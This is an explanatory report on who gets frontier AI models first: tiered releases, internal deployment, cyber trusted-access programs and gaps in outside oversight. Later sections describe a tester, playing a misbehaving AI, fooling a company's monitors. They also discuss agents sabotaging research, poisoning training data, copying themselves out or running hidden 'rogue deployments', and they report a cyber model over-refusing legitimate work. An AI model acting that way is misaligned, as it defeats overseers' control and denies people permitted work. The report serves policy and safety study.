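# Who gets the most capable AI models first, and what that means for oversight

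## How a new model passes from its developer to the public

The company that trains a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, uses it first. Outside testers and government agencies may get it next, then organizations that the company has vetted, and then the public. The public sometimes gets the model with stronger safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous actions or taking them itself. Restricted releases became common in 2026, and people now disagree about who should get access first. Some favor the defenders of computer systems, some favor governments, and some see little reason for the public to wait. Others worry mainly about the period when only the company has the model and nobody outside the company is monitoring what happens.

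On November 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Any paying customer can use Claude Fable 5.2, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research and pass a check. Both cost $8 per million input tokens (a token is a chunk of text, often part of a word), so only vetting separates the two groups of users. Releasing one model with different safeguards or permissions for different users is called a tiered release.

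A programmer who asks Fable 5.2, the public version, to reorganize some software gets the full model, but a filter may send a question about how to exploit a flaw in that software to an older, weaker model. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity questions go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to Claude Opus 5. A vetted security team can get an answer to the same question from Mythos 5.2, the restricted version. Outside the filtered subjects, the difference between the two versions is small. On a test of scientific research tasks, the public version scored 74.6% and the restricted one 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. For cybersecurity, Anthropic publishes only the Mythos scores, so outsiders can't tell from the published figures how much ability the filters withhold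 there.

Anthropic's own engineers were using the model before its launch, earlier than either group of customers. They used it for software migrations that the company says would otherwise have been infeasible.

### The stages of access

The table gives the usual pattern. Companies differ, and a model can skip a stage.

| Stage | Who has the model | What they can see | Safeguards | Who outside the company knows |
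|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | The training team | Outputs, full written reasoning, weights | Security around the weights, sealed test environments | Usually nobody |
| Internal deployment | Staff, sometimes contractors | Outputs and reasoning; some staff can change the model's instructions and permissions | Often fewer refusals and filters; monitoring of use | Regulators, in summary, where a law demands it |
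| Outside testers and governments | A few institutes and agencies | Outputs; sometimes full reasoning or internal documents; rarely weights | Sometimes off for the test | The testers, usually in confidence |
| Trusted-access programs | Vetted organizations and individuals | Outputs | Looser in the applicant's field | The public knows that the model exists |
| General availability | Any ordinary customer | Outputs, often with a summary of the reasoning | The developer's full set | Everyone |
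| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Outputs, reasoning, weights | Users can remove them | Everyone |

A model starts out as a series of checkpoints, which are copies of its weights saved during training. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who holds them can run, copy or change it, so the main safeguard at this stage is ordinary security against theft. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve developers. Eleven of the policies cover the protection of weights, and nine address when to test a model for dangerous abilities, typically during training as well as before and after release. All twelve commit the developer to safeguards on deployment, and eight set out conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. OpenAI's policy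 requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" abilities and during development for one with "Critical" abilities, regardless of the company's release plans.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organization that developed it. The paper distinguishes this from development, when people are still building the system and it does no real work yet. The model that employees use can differ considerably from the one customers later get. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal model may read private code, change experimental code and launch training runs. Some employees can rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to other models that it then directs. Developers accept this because they know their users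 and control the computers it runs on, and because an unrestricted model is more useful for research.

Developers do apply their own safeguards to internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, describes a review before internal deployment, monitoring of internal use after the fact, and filters and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that can block an action. How well such controls work depends partly on how many people have internal access, and that can be a large number. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure that about 50,000 outside contractors had used its models for eleven months without the filter against dangerous biology, because a setting meant for internal use had disabled it by accident.

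Outsiders learn about this stage mostly from the company. California requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that these summaries stay confidential and do not include the underlying test data.

Outside testers see a model next: METR, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Pre-release testing covers a model's abilities, its behavior and the strength of its safeguards. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before deployment. The system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety document released with the model, has sections on tests by METR and AISI. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through those sections. Testers may work on a version without safeguards to learn what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards.

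Outside reviewers get widely varying access. METR (2026) described in June how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, though METR added that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR had much less access when it reviewed the August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but did neither.

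A government agency may want early access to a model to use it as well as test it. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 deals with early access to models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.

Trusted-access programs then let outsiders use the model for their work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is meant for security professionals whose legitimate work sets off the filters, such as people who run authorized break-in tests. The program used to have one level of access and now has three. Organizations on Anthropic's developer platform or enterprise plan can apply for any of them, while independent researchers and bug hunters can get only the "Defense" tier. Anthropic says applicants prove their identity, describe their security work and attest to the security controls their tier requires. Those who pass get less filtered answers, but the model still runs on computers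 controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, as it does with Fable's customers.

OpenAI has a comparable scheme. At the end of April 2026, it limited access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to the security site AppSec Santa (2026).

At general availability, any customer can use the model, so its filters have to handle requests from all kinds of users. When Anthropic launched the first Fable model in June, it tuned the filters conservatively and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Customers see the answers and, with Anthropic's models, a summary of the reasoning written before each answer. Anthropic summarizes the reasoning partly to stop rivals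 from training their own models on it. Public release also produces information that regulators don't have to request, because users complain about the model, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it.

Some developers go further and publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model unobserved and retrain it until it no longer refuses anything, and the developer cannot take it back. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, but several Chinese companies publish theirs. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, as the leading open model on several benchmarks and close to Fable 5 in programming and agent work. Most of the earlier stages can be very short for a model like this, and its developer has no obligation to run a vetted program.

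Models sometimes move backward through the stages. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their June launch, and restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations only after the US government approved.

### Three kinds of access gap

An access gap is a difference in what people can do with AI, caused by which models they have. Access gaps arise in three quite different situations.

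A delayed release gives some users the model first and others later. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the date on its *System Card* (2026), and gave it to a small group of organizations through a program named Project Glasswing. Anthropic judged at the time that no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that a public model of the same class followed in less than three months, so people outside the program only had to wait.

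A difference in permissions does not shrink with time as a delay does. Someone who uses Fable 5.2 today has the current model but cannot use all of its capabilities until Anthropic changes the filters or accepts an application. The spring delay turned into this kind of gap in June, when the release of Fable 5 let the public catch up with the Glasswing partners in most subjects but not in cybersecurity.

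Some models are never released. In August Anthropic disclosed a system it called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the company as writing, "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally." Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them. Its lead over Mythos 5 is hard to measure. On an internal test of 449 real research and engineering problems from Anthropic's own work, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to 吕. But the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the same test, higher than its successor, so the test can hardly be a precise measure. A broader index put Model 2 ahead of Mythos 5 by about 1.5 points, with a wide margin of error.

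Outsiders can't easily tell whether an unreleased model is delayed or will never be released. A company that says it is not "currently" releasing a model may change its plans, and it may not know itself whether it will release an experimental one. The distinction still matters to anyone who wants to narrow the gap in access. An earlier release date shortens a delay, and fairer or faster vetting helps people who need approval to use a model. Neither helps when a company keeps a model for internal use only. The practical issue then is whether anyone outside the company can find out what it is doing with the model.

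### What oversight consists of

Overseeing a model means being able to know that it exists, examine it, influence decisions about it, and obtain a remedy when something goes wrong.

Outsiders need to know that a model exists before they can examine it, influence how it is used or seek a remedy for harm. The August report covered the period up to July 15, so the public heard of Model 2 at least a month after Anthropic had it. Examination ranges from reading the company's own account, as METR did in its review of that report, to running tests on the model or working inside the company. Outsiders have influence if they can get a release delayed, a safeguard strengthened or an internal use stopped. A government can order these changes. A tester's finding can sometimes bring them about, but the tester has less influence if the company can block publication. A remedy may be compensation, a correction,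 a penalty or an appeal. The Cyber Verification Program offers a modest remedy to security researchers whose legitimate work the filters block. A person harmed by a model that no outsider has heard of would struggle even to trace the harm to its source.

People who know about a model can't always examine it, and those who can examine it can't always influence how it is used. The existence of Mythos 5.2 is public knowledge, but very few people can examine it with its looser safeguards. Anyone can examine an open-weight model in detail, but once copies are in circulation, nobody, including the developer, has much influence over what happens to them.

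### From staged release to tiers

The idea of releasing a language model in steps goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, which continued a given text in convincing prose. The full version had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At first OpenAI published only the smallest version, with about 124 million, and said it feared the larger ones would help people produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. The company hoped the intervals would give it and others time to study how people used each version before a stronger one was out. It also gave larger versions early to academic partners, including Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies.

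*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019) reports what OpenAI and its partners had learned. Readers in Cornell's surveys rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next size down. Middlebury's researchers showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean either that delaying the release had worked or that the model was never very dangerous. The delay also depended on nobody else building the same model, and in August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published their own replica of the full version.

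OpenAI eventually released GPT-2's weights to the public, but in 2020 it kept the weights of its successor, GPT-3, and let customers send requests to the model over the internet. The governance researcher Toby Shevlane (2022) generalized from such cases in *Structured Access*. Under structured access, a developer lets people use a model but limits what they can do with it, and prevents them from undoing those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. The surest way to do this is to run the model on the developer's own computers. The aim is to prevent harmful uses while allowing safe ones. Developers need structured access to maintain different permissions for different users, because a filter offers little protection once a user has the weights.

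Irene Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 study, later moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Solaiman argued that the labels "open" and "closed" were too crude and set out six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted by the developer, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases let more people audit a system and build on it, but they give the developer less control over how it is used. More closed releases concentrate power in the developer's hands.

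Since then, developers have tied release decisions to tests of dangerous abilities. The first frontier safety policy appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to write their own. Developers have also begun to vary access by user. In 2019 OpenAI staged its release mostly by model size, giving the public a weaker version first and the full model later. Anthropic now offers the same model at two levels of permission on the same day, depending on who the user is, so its release does not fit at a single point on the gradient.

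The gradient also sorts systems by what outsiders can do with them, so it puts a closed model in constant use at the same level as one that sits idle. This mattered less for a model that wrote passable news stories. But Model 2 writes code and generates data for Anthropic, so the company benefits from it even if no one else ever does.

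## The case for giving vetted defenders access first

Cybersecurity is the field in which developers most often give chosen outsiders a model they withhold from the public. By September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a program that gave vetted defenders, the people responsible for securing software and networks, access to cyber capabilities that ordinary customers lacked. The three companies give similar reasons for doing this.

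### The argument

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some let an attacker steal data or take over a machine. A model that can find these flaws is useful both for repairing them and for exploiting them. Mythos Preview found flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of April 7. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

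Defenders often need offensive capabilities too. A security team may have to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, to learn how serious the flaw is or whether a repair works. A filter that blocks every exploit therefore also blocks some repair work.

A developer could keep such a model from everyone, but defenders would then be unprepared when somebody else released one. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on cyber tests within weeks. They put Chinese models three to seven months behind American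 ones. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China already has such models or will have them in slightly less than a year.

If attackers will soon have the ability anyway, defenders who get it first have time to repair flaws before attackers can find them. Flynn (2026), Google's vice president for security and privacy, called this period an "adaptation window" in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

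The companies also expect to learn from limited use. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it learns most by releasing systems carefully and improving them over time, which it calls "iterative deployment." It later gave an example in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Security researchers had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model meant for them, kept refusing legitimate work. OpenAI then trained a successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0% of the requests in a company test of advanced security tasks, up from 57.3%.

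That example concerns safeguards that block too much. Vetted professionals have little reason to misuse a model, so their work is less useful for finding safeguards that block too little. Anthropic planned to look for those by testing new filters on a weaker Opus model that the public could use.

### The head-start condition

A head start helps only if defenders can use it before it runs out. For any given flaw, the condition is:

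*time to find + time to confirm + time to repair + time to install the repair < time until attackers have a comparable model*

Defenders keep their head start until attackers can use a comparable model, which doesn't necessarily happen when a second company trains one. If that company also restricts its model, or releases it with filters that work, attackers still have to wait. The head start ends when somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model, when somebody steals one, or when a public model's filters fail.

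Anthropic's forecast of six to 12 months from June 2 means the wait would end roughly between early December 2026 and early June 2027. The partners had Mythos Preview by April 7 at the latest, so they would have about eight to 14 months in all.

A single flaw can easily be patched and its details published within that time. In a May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. By industry custom, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. The whole process, from report to publication, takes about two months.

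Thousands of flaws at once are harder to handle. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws and 1,094 were high or critical. At that rate, Anthropic expected the scan to yield nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. It estimated that it had reported 530 of them to maintainers by May 22, and maintainers had patched 75.

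Suppose maintainers made all 75 patches in the 45 days after the launch, a pace of about 50 a month. At that pace, they would repair about 400 of the 3,900 flaws by early December and about 700 by early June 2027. To repair all of them in time, they would need to work six to twelve times faster. Even at triple the pace, about half the flaws would remain in June 2027. These estimates exclude the time users take to install patches.

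The early pace was probably slower than the later one will be. Anthropic said the count was low because most reports were still within the customary 90 days before disclosure, and because some maintainers patch without announcing it. But it also said that the reports were arriving in "an already-overloaded security ecosystem", and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

A head start can still help if defenders don't repair every flaw in time, because each one they do repair is one fewer for attackers to find. How much it helps depends on how many flaws they repair, whether they repair the most dangerous ones first, and whether they could have done as much with models that everyone already had.

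### Three programs

The table compares the programs based on the companies' published terms, including Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), OpenAI's help pages, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

| | Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak (OpenAI) | Fairwind (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | April 2026 | February 2026; present tiers since August | September 2026 |
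| Size | 12 launch partners (counting Anthropic), over 40 more organizations, about 150 added in June | In April, expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | More than 650 partners |
| Selection | Organizations whose software many others depend on, if they meet security requirements | Identity checks, intended use, risk, and the applicant's ability to strengthen wider security | Governments, critical infrastructure and core technology platforms, after background checks |
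| Permitted uses | Finding and fixing flaws in the partner's own and open-source code; penetration testing | Blue tier: defensive work such as malware analysis. Red tier: authorized break-in tests and exploit development | Authorized attack simulation, reverse engineering, malware analysis |
| Monitoring | Since October: data kept for misuse monitoring, at most 25 approved users per organization | Misuse monitoring; hardware security keys for individuals; no use on behalf of customers | Partners limit access to security teams and track each employee's use |
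| Price | $100 million in shared credits, then $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens | Individuals need a paid plan, which doesn't guarantee approval | No price in the launch announcement |

Anthropic drew up a short initial list itself. In June it added about 150 organizations, looking for those where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications companies in more than 15 countries.

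In April, OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and proposed objective identity checks that software could increasingly carry out. But it kept its most permissive models for a smaller group. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) describes the limits in May. A verified defender could get GPT-5.5 to write an exploit for a published flaw and run it on a practice server. If the same defender asked for an attack on a live website, the model declined and suggested safer checks. GPT-5.5-Cyber, open to a few organizations that protect critical infrastructure, wrote the program for attacking the live website and tested it on a local server.

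The Daybreak tiers keep that division. On OpenAI's test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red access. Blue, the only tier individuals can apply for, helps mainly with routine defensive work.

Since the spring, Anthropic has widened access while OpenAI has become stricter about its newest models. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program, whose applications it reviews with the US government. Individuals may join the lowest tier, and Anthropic aims to answer those applicants within two days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced cyber abilities first and that Blue users would follow. OpenAI's current rules still give Blue users the ordinary safeguards on Astra, and even Red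 organizations need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

Google built its program around a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Partners use it with CodeMender, a tool that finds a flaw, writes a repair and tests it. Flynn says this costs a fraction of what a large frontier model would. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) pointed out that when Google restricted an earlier version in July, it had published neither prices nor selection criteria. At the September launch, Google at least named the kinds of organizations that get access first.

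In all three programs, the company that sells the model decides who gets it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Security vendors wanted frontier models in their own products, so a place in a program was also a commercial advantage. The developers had a commercial interest too, since selective access let them earn money from models they considered too dangerous to sell openly. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days.

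### What the programs have achieved

Anthropic reported that after one month, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 400 of these and another 1,600 milder ones. The partners hadn't published most of the details because attackers could use them before users installed patches, so outsiders can't check the total.

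Some results have outside support. Mozilla announced that it had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, traced the OpenBSD repair in the public code and found that the lines around it were indeed 27 years old. The six security firms that checked Anthropic's open-source reports confirmed about nine in ten, though Anthropic chose the firms and published the result.

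The repair rate depends on which flaws are counted. Anthropic's 75 patches for 530 serious flaws come to 14%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counted flaws of every severity and found 97 patches for 1,596 disclosures across 281 projects, or about 6%. Both figures date from May 22, when many maintainers had known about their flaws for only a few weeks.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier cited the low number of patches and the missing details as reasons for distrust. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic partly concedes this, saying that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws. Mythos may stand out more at exploiting them. In an Anthropic experiment that Willison quotes, Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts,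 and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The UK AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. If Schneier is right about finding flaws, defenders could have done much of the searching without special access, and restricting the model mainly kept others from using it for attacks.

The biggest repair totals support this reading. Users of Claude Security, a scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. OpenAI's comparable product, Codex Security, had helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws by April. Anthropic says Claude Security's customers moved quickly mainly because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for a volunteer.

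OpenAI has published less about what its restricted models have done. Its staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Together, the flaws let an attacker break out of one of V8's protective layers. Google fixed the flaw that OpenAI described in detail and gave it a public identifier, which is a form of outside confirmation. OpenAI also reported more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, but in August it was still working with partners to disclose and repair them. Google's launch announcement for Fairwind did not include totals.

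### Differential access

The idea behind these programs predates Mythos. A report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in May 2025 introduced the term "differential access" for shaping who can use advanced cyber models to give defenders an advantage over attackers. It recommended that developers restrict access more tightly as a model's cyber abilities grow. They should make a model with modest abilities available as widely as possible and encourage defenders to use it. With a stronger model, makers of operating systems and security products should face the fewest restrictions, smaller vendors and researchers should get fewer abilities, and everyone else should get ordinary safeguards. Developers should deny access by default to a model that could give a poorly funded gang the skills of a national intelligence service, though some defenders should still benefit from it.

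The argument against denying everyone access is that states and thieves will still try to get comparable models. If an adversary builds or steals one while defenders have none, the defenders face attacks they have had no chance to prepare for. The 2025 report called this an "offensive overhang".

It also suggested that a developer choose organizations based on how securely they could handle the model and how many others depend on them. Ee and Kraprayoon, who co-wrote it, returned to the subject a year later in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026). They recalled that they had proposed a small "rapid response force" of organizations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which then joined Glasswing.

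Yet Ee and Kraprayoon thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had taken up only half of the idea. The companies were managing access to keep dangerous abilities from attackers but had no concrete plan for using access to improve defenses where they were weakest. Besides access to a frontier model, a water utility needs a tool that fits its equipment, staff who can supervise the tool, and a way to test repairs without shutting off the water. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for this work, starting with services such as energy and water and with the software that many sectors share. They compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which gives a country more time but doesn't ensure that the country uses it well.

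Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt add that cost limits what defenders can do with a head start. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so few hospitals could afford to monitor their networks with it all day. They would also give the US government a larger role in choosing defenders, because it has threat intelligence that developers can't see. They argue that government software needs separate attention because outside companies don't maintain it.

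### Slow repair, leaks and excluded defenders

Maintainers were struggling with the number of reports even before Glasswing. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, describing how he spent hours a day on them. Most were no longer nonsense, so Stenberg had to read them. A joint report by three security organizations, quoted by CyberScoop, concluded that organizations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, because attackers using AI will find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

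Installing patches is also slow, because hospitals and utilities run their systems around the clock and every patch risks an interruption. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that finding flaws faster gives attackers more openings if the organizations that run the software can't keep up. A program that only finds flaws could leave operators who patch late worse off.

Anthropic is responding by shifting its support from finding flaws toward repairing them. Many Glasswing partners now use the model to write patches, and in August the company set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source security. Google makes a similar promise for CodeMender, which Flynn says takes minutes to produce tested patches that took people weeks. People still have to review and install the patches. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, argues that finding and patching flaws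 quickly is a better strategy than tiering access. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says controlled access may gain time but is unlikely to last.

A leak can also end the head start early. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to it, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's habits. They reportedly kept using it for about two weeks, though not for attacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems, according to The Next Web.

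David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, wasn't surprised by the episode. Thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and Lindner thought each added person made a leak more likely. The episode is weak evidence for Lindner's other conclusion, that China must already have got in. It shows that outsiders could use the model with an insider's help. A company can cut off such users, but it can't recall stolen weights.

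Developers therefore face a trade-off, because a larger group repairs more software but also leaks more easily. Anthropic has tried to ease this trade-off by giving people the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products in which Mythos 5 works in the background and the customer receives only a patch or an alert, and cannot ask the model for an exploit. Vetted red teams still need direct access because their work requires exploits.

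Defenders outside the chosen group object instead to being left out. In April, several US banks had Mythos Preview while European banks did not. Michael Theurer, Germany's chief banking supervisor, urged European governments to ask Anthropic or the US administration for access, according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have it so that they could compete on equal terms, Retail Banker International reported. Anthropic was already planning to include European and British banks after security checks, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2026). OpenAI wrote to the European Commission to offer its support, according to Payment Expert (2026). Foreign partners remained in a weak position even after the June expansion, because Anthropic paused the rollout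 in response to a US decision barring foreign nationals.

Supporters of the programs answer that a repair to shared software protects everyone who installs it. A small bank outside Glasswing benefits when Mozilla fixes Firefox or volunteers fix Linux. But banks also depend on their own old systems, which outside partners are unlikely to scan. Since August, companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. That helps a bank with programmers who can act on the findings more than it helps a clinic that buys all its software and has nobody to install updates.

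## The case that early access escapes oversight

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and the first Glasswing partners had it by April 7. The public heard of the model in March only because Anthropic had misconfigured a publishing system, according to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Several groups of researchers worry about periods like these six weeks because, in their view, the people who get a frontier model first also use it with the fewest restrictions and the least outside supervision.

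### Why testing at release may come too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that a powerful model can endanger people who never use it while it is still inside the company that developed it. Somebody may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may act in ways nobody intended. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this. Testing before sale makes sense for cars because crash tests mainly protect the people who buy them. METR prefers to compare AI with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strict precautions long before there is a product.

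Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, draws the same comparison with laboratories in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*. A reader replied that aircraft are a better comparison. Engineers can test the parts on the ground, but eventually they have to fly the whole plane, and then it can damage its surroundings. If the reader is right, some of the danger is unavoidable, because nobody can fully test an AI system without using it.

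The argument rests on four claims: staff get the strongest model first, they use it with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, most outside scrutiny starts around release, and serious harm can happen before then. Direct evidence supports the claims about access and permissions. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. METR had GPT-5 for three weeks before release, and OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer.

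Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Mythos Preview working on research, model training and security, sometimes with little human interaction. Although the model could not manage access controls, Anthropic acknowledged that it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about. Besides helpful-only models, *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists internal versions fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible, to measure the worst case, and versions trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. The essay warns that some of these may never go through a full safety evaluation because no release is planned.

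The evidence on outside scrutiny is mixed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said that outsiders finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment. Another said that outside tests for scheming, cyberattack skills and awareness of being tested were completed before broad internal use, but that other outside tests were not. Since then, METR has examined unreleased models at four companies, so the claim that early access escapes outside scrutiny is weaker than it was in January 2025. However, the companies took part voluntarily, and the dispute is still over whether early access leads to harm.

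### How harm could happen inside a company

An insider who wants to do harm may have both a helpful-only model and access to the systems that train and guard it. Delaney and colleagues assess this risk by means, motive and opportunity. The means are whatever an internal model can do for a malicious employee that a public one can't. Staff vetting and records of security violations bear on motive. Opportunity depends on how many people have access and whether anyone monitors them. Companies have given many people models with weaker safeguards, including the 50,000 Anthropic contractors who worked without the biology filter. The claim that one such person could cause a catastrophe is an inference, and METR's essay cites no case of an employee trying. METR also objects to insiders' power in principle, because society probably doesn't want a few people deciding in secret how to use an extremely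 capable system.

Theft is different because switching the model off doesn't end the risk. As METR points out, thieves can take the weights for as long as the company keeps them. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, add that a foreign rival that wants to catch up with the leading company, rather than trail it by months, has to steal a model before its release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the companies' security at roughly level 3 of 5 on a scale by the think tank RAND. That is probably enough to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but not a determined state.

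Lesser breaches have already happened. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Neither breach involved stolen weights, as Delaney and Acharya describe them. Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder, but a thief would gain more from it.

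The model itself may also misbehave unnoticed. An agent with access to company systems could tamper with safety research, hide weaknesses in code, poison the training data of later models or copy itself elsewhere. Anthropic assessed these possibilities for Mythos Preview and judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models."

The best outside evidence on misbehavior comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept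 it running once the company seriously tried to shut it down.

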